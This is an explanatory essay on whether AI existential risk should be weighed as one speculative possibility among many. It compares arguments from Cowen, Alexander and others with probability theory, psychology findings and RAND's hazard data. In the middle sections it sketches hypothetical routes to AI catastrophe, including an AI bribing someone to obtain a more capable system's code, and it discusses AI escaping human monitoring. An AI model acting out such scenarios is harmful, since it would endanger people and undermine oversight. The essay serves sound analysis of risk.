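# Should AI existential risk be weighed as one speculative possibility among many?

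## What does it mean to call AI catastrophe one distant possibility among many?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid strike that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts the possible causes into natural events such as a supervolcanic eruption, human acts such as nuclear war, and emerging threats such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals. An AI catastrophe is an existential catastrophe that AI causes, because people either lose control of an AI system or use one to do enormous harm. Kasirzadeh explains that it could come through an abrupt takeover or through a slow build-up of smaller harms that weakens society until some ordinary shock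 brings it down.

People who have thought hard about AI disagree about how seriously to take the possibility of an AI catastrophe. In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) responded to the psychologist Steven Pinker's reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker (2026) replied in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Part of the wider dispute is about whether AI catastrophe deserves special attention when the future could go in a great many directions, several of them terrible.

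### Cowen's passage

The economist Tyler Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog on 27 March 2023. Cowen (2023) writes that most living Americans have known only American dominance and slow technological change, and that AI is about to end the slow change. He argues that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea where they would lead, and that nobody is better placed today. He concludes that anyone who argues at length about whether AI will kill us all is talking themselves into "an illusion of predictability".

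He adds that longer arguments of this kind tend to be more pessimistic, whether or not the pessimism is justified. Destruction is easy to describe (his word for it is "boom!"), while a future in which things hold together has countless parts that no one can describe in advance.

Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and says the fact that it can be put on a par with those futures "simply should not impress you very much". By "distant" he seems to mean improbable or hard to foresee, since he expects upheaval from AI fairly soon.

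Cowen does not conclude from this that people should ignore the danger. In the same essay he supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and mentions that he has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. In a Bloomberg column that November, Cowen (2023) called making AI safer "a project we should continue to encourage". He does oppose halting AI, but for that he relies on a separate argument, that standing still is not an option anyway.

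His later remarks mostly take the same position. According to TBPN Digest (2025), an unofficial summary of an April 2025 interview, he did not rule out the risk but wanted those who warn of it to make their case in peer-reviewed journals, as climate researchers had done. *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a March 2026 column that The Free Press lists among his pieces, warns that America's enemies will not slow down if its government does.

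Cowen has also questioned whether worriers invest as though they believe their own warnings. The journalist Tom Chivers had explained that he would not bet against the stock market because he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some real chance that it kills everyone, in which case his winnings would be useless. Cowen (2026), in *Mistakes in financial economics*, replied that worriers could keep their shares and still spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out when prices collapse. He argued that most of the bad scenarios include a stage of visible disaster during which investors could still cash in. Few worriers buy these options, and Cowen suspects that deep down they sense it "really won't be that bad after all". The commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the worriers he knows mostly give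 bullish advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this brings some chance of extinction, but only the transformation matters much to an investor. That answer does not rebut Cowen's point about intermediate disasters. But the dispute is about whether worriers believe what they say, and their failure to buy put options is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

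One remark from July 2026 fits less well. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said he expects strong AI to be good on balance. He also said that one should be "broadly agnostic" about any change so big, and that "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." He was talking about careers and politics, not extinction, but here he treats agnosticism as a reason to worry, when in 2023 it was his reason for being unimpressed. The difference comes from a premise he supplied in the talk, that life is pretty good now and can always get worse, which also holds for extinction.

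### The same comparison, turned round

On 30 May 2023, two months after Cowen's essay, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives nuclear war and pandemics as examples of those risks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It covers only extinction, which is narrower than existential risk, and doesn't specify whether the cause would be loss of control or human misuse.

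Cowen and the signatories both place the danger from AI among other possibilities, but they compare it to different things. Cowen compares it to the many futures that anyone can imagine and that no one plans around. The signatories compare it to dangers, such as nuclear war, that have already killed people and that governments already spend money on. Nearly all the persuasion depends on this choice, because people have reason to relax about a risk if it ranks with imagined futures, but reason to act if it ranks with nuclear war.

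Taken literally, "alongside" only puts AI on a list and doesn't indicate how high it ranks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further in its headline, which placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked for the same level of effort that the world had put into nuclear dangers. Engadget's headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, then used almost exactly Cowen's phrase to make the opposite point.

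The meaning of these comparisons also depends on what they treat as equal. Kasirzadeh notes that people use "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its consequences. Cowen seems to mean that the possibilities are equally probable, or that we are equally ignorant of their probabilities. The Center's comparison is closer to a claim that the dangers are equally serious. Two dangers can be equally probable but differ a millionfold in what they would destroy, so both comparisons could be right.

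Neither text gives much reason to think that AI belongs with the risks it is grouped with. Cowen's historical examples support the view that people forecast badly, but they do not show that all the things people forecast are equally likely. Hendrycks draws an analogy with pandemics, which he said were not on the public's radar before COVID-19. The analogy is a useful reminder that a danger most people considered remote in 2019 became a global emergency a few months later. It cannot show that AI will do the same, because many other things the public was not thinking about in 2019 still get no public attention.

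### Four claims in one phrase

A person who calls AI catastrophe one possibility among many may mean any of these:

1. Many rival futures make this one improbable.
2. The evidence for it is too thin to count.
3. If this danger counts, every far-fetched danger must count too.
4. Effort is scarce, and other dangers have an equal claim on it.

The claim that AI catastrophe is one possible future among many is about its probability. Alexander reads Cowen this way in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, as if a hundred possible futures each had a one per cent chance. People more often estimate a probability by counting past cases. The set of cases they count is the reference class, and the frequency of the event within it is the base rate. If three of a thousand similar houses burned last year, an insurer would use a base rate of 0.3 per cent a year. AI has no obvious reference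 class. Cowen compares it to fire and the printing press, both of which humanity survived, but a critic can easily pick a class with worse outcomes.

When no reference class fits, people use subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something, which need not come from a frequency or a model. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, gave one when he put the probability of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such a number is a sincere report of a belief, but whether it should persuade anyone else depends on the reasons behind it.

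The claim about thin evidence concerns an estimate's evidence base, meaning what the estimate rests on: past frequencies, a tested model, observed precursors, or argument alone. A forecast of next year's road deaths rests on past frequencies. Cowen has complained for years that the case for AI catastrophe has nothing comparable. Before the release of GPT-4 he told the magazine The Point, in an interview excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, "I just don't see the evidence", because a language model does not think and cannot act on the physical world in the way the scenario requires. Those reasons are weaker now, and at DeepMind in 2026 he was "completely willing to accept" the idea of very powerful AI. His more general complaint has held up better. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) posted a description of his position, according to which the worriers "need to make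 a more convincing case" and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain.

Thin evidence does not make a danger improbable, and someone with no evidence has no better reason to assign it a low probability than a high one. The extreme case is deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or the model that links actions to outcomes. Europeans in 1450 were in that state about the printing press, since few could have listed the Wars of Religion among its possible outcomes. Cowen thinks AI puts everyone in the same position. This makes his 2023 passage hard to interpret, because if nobody can foresee these futures, it is not clear how anybody can know that each is "pretty unlikely". Perhaps he means only that any detailed story about the future is unlikely to come true, which also applies to the pleasant stories.

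The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh said in a May 2026 speech (Australian Treasury, 2026) that the tools of economics suit marginal changes and risks that can be priced. He said economists are less comfortable with enormous events whose low probabilities are themselves uncertain.

The worry about far-fetched dangers comes from the arithmetic of expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a language model that gives wrong medical advice 1 per cent of the time. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. When the outcome is extinction, even a tiny probability produces a large expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 8,000 lives. If that calculation is a reason to take AI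 risk seriously, it seems to be a reason to take any imaginable catastrophe seriously. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, illustrated this with a list. Synthetic biology might kill everyone, social media might collapse societies, and video games might hold people in virtual lives until nobody has children. Universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have condemned humanity to dwindle away. Smith has since revised his own estimate of AI doom, in what the interviewer Liron Shapira called "a major update". His list still needs an answer, because anyone who applies this reasoning to AI has to explain why it doesn't apply equally to video games.

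The argument from scarcity doesn't require doubting the danger, though the people who make it often do. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, quote the Center for AI Safety's sentence and object that talk of extinction could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in September 2026, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, that AI is already doing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. The Center had said in its press release that it was crucial to address present harms as well. Someone who says that pandemics deserve as much effort as AI still concedes that AI deserves some.

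A person can accept any one of these four claims and reject the rest. For example, a foundation officer reviewing an application from a laboratory that studies how to keep advanced AI under control might believe only that rival futures make catastrophe improbable. She might put the chance at one in ten thousand, think her evidence for that figure is decent, see no reason to treat video games the same way, and have money to spare. She may well fund the laboratory, because even a one in ten thousand chance of losing everybody is a large expected loss.

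If her only objection is thin evidence, she will not assign any probability, even a low one, and she may ask the laboratory for experiments before anything else. If she cares only about treating far-fetched dangers alike, she can think an AI catastrophe likely and the evidence good, and, with a big enough budget, pay for work on every danger on Smith's list. If only scarcity troubles her, she can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, call the evidence strong, dismiss the video games, and still send half the money to a vaccine programme.

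## Do the many other possible futures make an AI catastrophe less likely?

Someone who reads Cowen's remark about distant possibilities as arithmetic might list a hundred ways the next century could go. In one, AI brings long lives and cheap energy. In another, progress stalls and AI ends up about as important as the spreadsheet. One of the hundred is "AI catastrophe". Having no idea which will come true, this person gives them all the same chance, and so puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent.

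This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours one over another. John Maynard Keynes gave it that name in 1921, although he did not favour it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). The principle works well enough for a contestant who knows only that a prize is behind one of three closed doors. The contestant should give each door a one-in-three chance.

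Futures, unlike doors, can be divided and counted in many ways. Suppose a second person splits "AI catastrophe" into ten routes, such as an engineered plague, an automated war or a slow loss of political control, and leaves the other 99 lines alone. Ten of the 109 lines are now catastrophes, so the same rule gives about 9 per cent. A third person, who finds this alarmist, splits each of the other 99 futures into ten versions and leaves the catastrophe whole, so it is one line in 991, or 0.1 per cent. The highest answer is about ninety times the lowest, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

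In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton works through Keynes's illustration of the problem. A book is in the next room, and we know nothing about its cover. We have no reason to favour red over not red, so red gets a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get one half, and the three probabilities already add up to 150 per cent.

Listing possibilities as finely as we can doesn't generally make them equally likely. It works for two coin tosses, where "no heads, one head, two heads" becomes four equal cases once we count both ways of getting one head, but only because we already know that the tosses are fair and independent. Colours have no finest list, since any band of the spectrum can be divided into narrower bands. Using bands of equal width doesn't help either, because the probabilities then depend on the scale. If every 100 nanometres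 of wavelength gets the same chance, violet-to-green (400 to 500) is as likely as orange-to-red (600 to 700). But the first band is 150 terahertz wide in frequency and the second only about 70, so an even spread over frequency makes the first more than twice as likely. Physics doesn't determine which scale an ignorant person should use, and possible futures don't even have a scale to divide.

Defenders of the principle hold that it tells people how to manage their ignorance, because assigning uneven probabilities would amount to claiming to know something. Critics reply that a person in complete ignorance should give a range, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1, or no probability at all. Defenders can also point out that nobody worries about redescribing the three doors. That is fair, but the doors are on a par because someone built three doors and hid one prize, not because of ignorance,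 and nothing similar holds for the hundred futures.

Norton goes further and drops the assumption that a probability can represent ignorance. On his account, completely neutral evidence equally supports every claim that could be true or false, including a claim and its denial. Splitting a claim into parts doesn't change this. "AI will cause a catastrophe" then has as much support as "AI will not cause a catastrophe", though probably nobody's evidence about AI is completely neutral.

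### Unlikely stories in a likelier class

Cowen is right that all *specific* scenarios are pretty unlikely, but an outcome can still be likely if many different scenarios lead to it. A man of ninety is very unlikely to die on any particular Tuesday, but he will probably die within ten years.

The same holds for routes to disaster. If there are twenty mutually exclusive routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, a sceptic can correctly call each one unlikely and still face a total of 10 per cent. If the routes are instead independent and can overlap, the total is about 9.5 per cent, so exclusivity makes little difference. Whether the total is sensible depends on whether 0.5 per cent is a sensible figure for each route, which can't be settled by adding them up.

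In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort every way AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories. This scope is narrower than AI catastrophe because it excludes permanent tyranny and extinction through falling births, but it includes both misuse and loss of control. The killing is either unintentional or intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or the AI itself. Every such event fits at least one category, and Critch and Tsimerman assign each to the first that fits to avoid double counting.

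Each heading comes with a story. In the unintentional one, robots gain legal rights, become most of the world's consumers and voters, and cover farmland with solar panels because that is more profitable, until most people starve. In the state version, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when red lines are crossed, and one reprisal sets off the next. In another, a besieged robotics company vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen. In a fourth, a group of people who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in a simulated world until they have removed the mistakes. In the last, a social-media AI sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another firm, who hands over the code of a far more capable system.

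The story with the bag of cash is unlikely to come true as told. A story with ten steps, each 70 per cent likely given the ones before, has less than a 3 per cent chance of coming true, and several steps in this one look much less likely than 70 per cent. But the heading it illustrates covers any case in which an AI system comes to intend mass killing and manages it somehow, with or without the cash or the robot. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories for people who ask "but how?", which a story can answer without being a forecast.

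Their classification can't supply a probability, and they don't offer one. One could classify the destruction of humanity by hot-air balloons in the same way, according to whether the cause was an accident, a state, a company, an individual or the balloons themselves. The number of headings is also a choice. An earlier paper, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), grouped large-scale risks from AI by who would be accountable for them, and stated that "many exhaustive taxonomies are possible". Counting headings to get a probability therefore repeats the mistake of counting the hundred futures.

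It is just as easy to divide up survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, three philosophers writing mainly about loss of control, describe four ways in which humanity might come through:

- The science proves too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful systems emerge, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
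- Some have goals that would destroy us, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Catastrophe requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is the product of their four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of working, the probability of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. At 50 per cent each, it is 6.25 per cent, and at 10 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent. A ninefold difference in confidence in each safeguard, between 10 and 90 per cent, therefore changes the probability of catastrophe by a factor of more than six thousand.

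On this model, catastrophe is the outcome that requires several things to happen, which fits Cowen's complaint about nine-part arguments for doom. Cappelen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. People who dismiss the danger rely on at least one survival story, usually without naming it, and the survival stories are speculative too. A ban would need the agreement of every country that stands to gain from breaking it. Monitoring would have to work for thousands of years against systems that keep improving. They think these difficulties make the 90 per cent figures unreasonable. One can disagree, and I expect most sceptics would bet on the science being harder than it looks, but that disagreement is about AI, and dividing up the possible futures differently doesn't avoid it.

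### What a list does to people's judgment

Splitting a possibility into parts shouldn't change its probability, but it does change how probable people think it is. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events more than the events themselves. A possibility's judged probability rises when the specific cases it includes are spelled out, and falls when the alternatives are.

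Doctors do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69 per cent, and they put gastroenteritis at 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group.

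In a second test, 52 specialists in Tel Aviv considered the case of a retired farmer with a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival beyond ten years. Only one of the four could happen, yet the average estimates added up to 164 per cent. The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. One group of medical students in Toronto put the farmer's chance of leaving hospital alive at 78 per cent, and a second group put his chance of dying there at 21 per cent, for a total of 99.

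A reader who has just finished five vivid accounts of human extinction may well overestimate its probability, but such accounts don't always have this effect. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing typical cases made no difference to people's estimates and that listing atypical ones lowered them. The robot with the bag of cash, an atypical case, may therefore have made extinction seem less likely to some readers.

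Cowen's reminder that there are many other futures acts on the same weakness, but it lowers the estimate by bringing the alternatives to mind, much as the longer list halved the figure for gastroenteritis. The lower estimate may be more accurate. A doctor who had forgotten about appendicitis should lower her estimate for gastroenteritis when reminded of it, and someone who has spent a year reading only about AI takeover may also have forgotten some futures. But the reminder helps only to the extent that the person had overlooked something. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For AI, that means comparing "catastrophe" with "no catastrophe" and then breaking both down in equal detail.

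### Alexander's starship

In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. This is an unfair summary of Cowen, who expected upheaval and was funding alignment research. But it does describe the mistake of going from "no one can foresee those futures" to the conclusion that a particular future is too remote to worry about.

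Alexander's main example is an alien starship a hundred miles long that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. Nobody has any idea what it will do. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or settle Venus, or they might be long dead. Someone could list a hundred such possibilities, including "the aliens kill all humans", and conclude that the danger is 1 per cent. Alexander objects that the possibilities aren't equally specific or equally likely. The list could include aliens whose religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years, and that surely shouldn't count for as much as "they want to study us".

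The starship example shows that ignorance alone is no reason to feel safe. It is less useful for judging how worried to be about AI, because the ship is already in the sky and plainly belongs to somebody powerful, whereas in March 2023 a sceptic could say that nothing comparable was in sight.

Alexander considers two other things Cowen might have meant. One is that nobody has proved the danger, so people should treat it as zero. He compares this to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between humans. No one had studied the question, so there was no evidence either way.

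The other, an argument from base rates, is more serious. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed humanity, so the base rate is about zero. Alexander answers with a different reference class. He says that a more intelligent species has arisen from an older one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and wiped out its predecessor each time, which makes the base rate about 100 per cent.

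Laplace's rule of succession, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, turns the two records into forecasts. Under the rule, after N identical results in a row, the probability that the next is the same is (N + 1)/(N + 2). After a hundred harmless inventions, the next has a 101/102 chance of being harmless, which leaves about a 1 per cent chance of disaster. After twelve displaced species, the thirteenth has a 13/14 chance of being displaced too, or about 93 per cent. One formula probably doesn't suit every subject, but both forecasts use the same one, so the difference between 1 and 93 per cent comes entirely from the choice of reference class.

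Both reference classes have problems. The record of human ancestors is patchy, and some of those predecessors may have evolved into their successors rather than being wiped out. Nearly all the inventions were tools with no aims of their own. The two sides were already arguing about whether advanced AI will be more like the printing press or a rival species. Alexander accepts this, calling the exchange "reference class tennis" and using his own class only to cancel Cowen's.

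He then offers his own rule. Someone with total uncertainty about a statement (his example is "are bloxors greeblic?") should give it 50 per cent, and anyone who gives another figure is claiming to know something. Keynes's book discusses the same rule. A totally uncertain person who followed it would give 50 per cent to AI destroying humanity, 50 per cent to AI making everyone rich and safe, and 50 per cent to AI fizzling out and changing very little. Those futures exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to 150 per cent. The rule seems sensible for bloxors because the question is posed with just two possible answers and no rival questions alongside it.

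Alexander's demand that Cowen give reasons for "pretty unlikely" still holds, but it applies equally to Alexander's own estimate. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent and said he had thought about it a lot, but the reply doesn't include his reasons for that number.

### Warnings that failed

People have predicted the end of the world for a very long time, and it has not happened. This record is a better argument for Cowen's side than the number of possible futures.

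William Miller, an American preacher, predicted that the world would end between March 1843 and March 1844, then moved the date to 22 October 1844. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *11 dead wrong prophecies of doom* (2012) lists him along with the broadcaster Harold Camping, who was sure the world would end in September 1994 and then on 21 May 2011. In South Korea in the autumn of 1992, thousands of people waited for the Rapture, and four killed themselves before the deadline passed.

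A believer in AI risk will say that these people were reading scripture, which has no bearing on computers. The physicist Heinz von Foerster is harder to dismiss, because he worked from data. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, 1960), written with two colleagues and published in *Science*, fitted an equation to historical population figures. The equation had the number of people on Earth reaching infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. LatestLY's *End of the World on Friday, November 13, 2026?* reports scientists' view that the paper was a warning about runaway growth and not a literal forecast, which is surely right, since no population can be infinite. Even the warning proved wrong, as population growth slowed and the date passed.

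In 2018 Guy McPherson, an emeritus professor of ecology at the University of Arizona, predicted that climate change would make humans extinct no later than 2026, according to the Cyprus Mail's *All the usual culprits prophesying disaster with AI putting its oar in* (2026). That deadline is a few weeks away, and even people who are very alarmed about the climate think he exaggerated.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Alexander quotes in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, gives the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s as an example of a doubtful alarm that had consequences. The campaigners felt certain that they were saving the world, and Aaronson has never read of one who had "a smidgen of doubt". Their fears had some basis, since Chernobyl did melt down, but their certainty was not evidence of how large the danger was.

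The standard reply to such lists is that survivors can only ever observe failed warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be around to record one that came true. If each warning on a thousand planets had a one in five chance of being right, about 328 planets would still have people after five warnings, all with a record of five false alarms. The sixth warning would still have a one in five chance of being right. If the warnings on another thousand planets were worthless, all thousand would still have people, and they would have the same record.

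The reply is sound, but people can take it too far. Miller's prediction still counts as a failure, because anyone alive in 1845 knew that he had been wrong. The failed warnings are also still some evidence. Inhabitants who began with even odds on which kind of planet they were on might notice that survivors on the safe planets outnumber survivors on the others by three to one, and put the chance that the warnings are worthless at about 75 per cent. Philosophers dispute whether counting observers in this way is legitimate. Even if it is, the five failures raise that chance only from 50 to 75 per cent, much less than five failures out of five might seem to justify.

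Survivorship bias also doesn't affect the record of warnings about disasters that leave people alive to check, and that record is mixed. Epidemiologists spent years predicting a serious respiratory pandemic, and one arrived in 2020. Newspapers don't print lists of warnings that came true, so the familiar lists of failed prophecies are a one-sided sample.

Alexander made a different point in December 2024 about people who warn repeatedly as a danger gets closer. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) version, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. After the same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams, he thinks she is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander concludes that saying "this may be the time" about something that will happen eventually doesn't count as a failed prediction.

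Suppose the doctor is initially 80 per cent sure that the drug becomes lethal at some dose below 1,000 milligrams, with every dose in that range equally likely to be the threshold, and 20 per cent sure that it is harmless throughout the range. The chance that the first 100 milligrams kills the patient is then 8 per cent. If he works his way up to 900 milligrams unharmed, her confidence that there is a lethal dose in the range should fall from 80 per cent to about 29 per cent. But the threshold, if there is one, must now lie in the last 100 milligrams, so the chance that the next step kills him has risen from 8 per cent to about 29 per cent. The patient is right that her theory has become less likely, but the doctor is right to be more afraid of the next step than of any before it.

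Each new AI model that does no great harm should make worriers somewhat less sure that a catastrophic level of capability exists, but it needn't make them less worried about the next model. The size of each effect depends on how much of the range of capability is left. The analogy with pharmacology fails here, because pharmacologists know that nearly everything is poisonous at some dose, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. When Alexander says "will happen eventually", he assumes what Cowen doubts.

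The failed warnings do weaken one kind of evidence, the conviction of the person giving the warning. Miller, Camping and the campaigners against nuclear power were all sincere. Von Foerster also had data and an equation. His readers would have done better to ask what had to continue for his forecast to come true. It required the rate of population growth to keep rising, and that rate began to fall before the decade ended.

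## How does the evidence for AI catastrophe differ from the evidence for other dangers?

Human extinction has no base rate because it has never happened. People can instead estimate how often a triggering event occurs, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, and how likely that event is to cause extinction. The evidence is often much better for one of these estimates than for the other.

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of the risks that could set civilisation back worldwide, or end the human species, within 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security gave the job to RAND, a non-profit research organisation, which published the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. The report covers six hazards and describes the quality of the evidence for each. Its scope is wider than existential risk, since most global disasters would leave survivors.

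| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record, telescope observations | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur; weaker on timing and global effects | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
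| Climate change | Under 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | Observations and models, firmest for the near term | Rising |
| Pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, slight for laboratory accidents and engineered germs | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

RAND expects the risks from asteroids and volcanoes to hold steady or shrink, and these are also the two dangers whose past frequency is known. The two facts are probably connected, because past events are a good guide to future ones only while the process behind them stays the same, and people don't change how often asteroids arrive or magma rises. RAND attributes the rising risks to current or expected human activity. A government that considered only dangers with known past frequencies would therefore tend to pick the ones that aren't getting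 worse.

### Asteroids

Scientists can estimate the rate of asteroid impacts far larger than any that people have witnessed. Small objects hit the Earth often, and observers have recorded thousands of these impacts. As the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, scientists use the small impacts to find how frequency varies with energy, then extend that relation to the large ones.

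RAND's figures give an idea of the relation. An object 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, arrives about once a century. One of 300 metres, which could devastate a country, arrives about every 100,000 years, and one of 3,000 metres, which would cause devastation worldwide, about every 10 million years. Between the smallest size and the largest, the diameter grows a hundredfold and the frequency falls by a factor of 100,000. A power law fits those two endpoints:

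frequency ∝ diameter^(−2.5)

The exponent is 2.5 because 100 to the power of 2.5 is 100,000.

The middle figure doesn't lie on that curve. Going from 30 to 300 metres makes impacts 1,000 times rarer, but going from 300 to 3,000 makes them only 100 times rarer. Extending the trend from the two smaller sizes would therefore predict a 3,000-metre impact once in 100 million years, which is ten times too rare. Rounding may account for part of the mismatch, but it still shows why scientists want evidence beyond extrapolation. Geologists can look for traces of ancient impacts, and astronomers can count the objects that pass near the Earth.

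The rest of the estimate relies on physics. At a given speed and density, an object's energy grows with the cube of its diameter, so a 3,000-metre asteroid hits with a million times the energy of a 30-metre one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how scientists use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. Combining that threshold with the impact rate gives a probability of global catastrophe.

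At one impact per 10 million years, the chance in any century is about one in 100,000. The chance of extinction is lower, because some people might survive.

A probability that small is useful only if the calculation is sound. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, points out that the chance of a mistake in the assessment often matters more than the resulting estimate, especially for improbable disasters. For example, if there were a one in 1,000 chance that the asteroid model was badly wrong, that could easily outweigh an estimate of one in 100,000. Asteroid researchers can reduce this doubt by checking the model against old craters and telescope surveys.

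### Supervolcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics

RAND puts the annual chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000. That is about one in 150 over a century, more than 600 times the chance of a 3,000-metre asteroid strike.

The rate for supereruptions comes from past frequencies, as the asteroid rate partly does, but their effects are less clear. If the rate has held throughout our species' roughly 300,000 years, people have already lived through about twenty. This is some reason to think that most supereruptions leave survivors, although we couldn't have observed a past in which everyone died. RAND reports that scientists understand the regional effects fairly well but know less about the global effects, because the geological record has gaps, the models are uncertain and volcano monitoring is inadequate. It also found no credible way to prevent an eruption, so we can have good evidence about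 a danger without having a useful way to respond to it.

We have better evidence about the consequences of nuclear war than about what would trigger it. Governments have tested the weapons, so the blast and radiation are well understood. The indirect effects, such as damage to the climate and harvests, are harder to predict, but RAND notes that researchers have studied them more than the effects of many other global disasters. RAND says a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and cause ecological damage that could end in extinction.

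The record of nuclear war consists of one war in which a country used the weapons, in 1945, and several crises that might have led to another. These crises are observed precursors, which show that the early stages of a disaster can happen but don't give a rate for the disaster itself. Laplace's rule of succession, in its longer form, does give an estimate: after *n* years without a nuclear attack, the chance of another *m* years without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 81 such years, and with 74 to go until 2100, the chance of no attack by then is 82/156, or about 53 per cent, which leaves a 47 per cent chance of at least one.

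I doubt anyone should plan around that 47 per cent. The rule treats all years alike, but leaders' decisions can change the risk of nuclear war very quickly. This is probably why published estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80 per cent.

Pandemics can start naturally or through human action, and the evidence for the two differs. Natural outbreaks have a long history, and RAND finds strong evidence that they will become more common. It finds little evidence on the likelihood of a pandemic from a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered germ. No natural pandemic has come close to killing everyone, so people who fear extinction from disease mostly fear engineered pandemics. Centuries of data on plague and influenza help with understanding the biology, but not with estimating how likely anyone is to build and release something worse.

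### AI and alien invasion

RAND's 2024 assessment gave no probability for an AI-enabled catastrophe, which includes AI making wars and pandemics worse as well as AI escaping human control. It described the likelihood as deeply uncertain and dependent on human decisions about how to build and use the technology. There was little data on the likelihood or the consequences, and few rigorous models to make up for it. A table of ways to reduce each hazard lists recovery from an AI disaster as "not applicable", because so little is known about what form the disaster would take.

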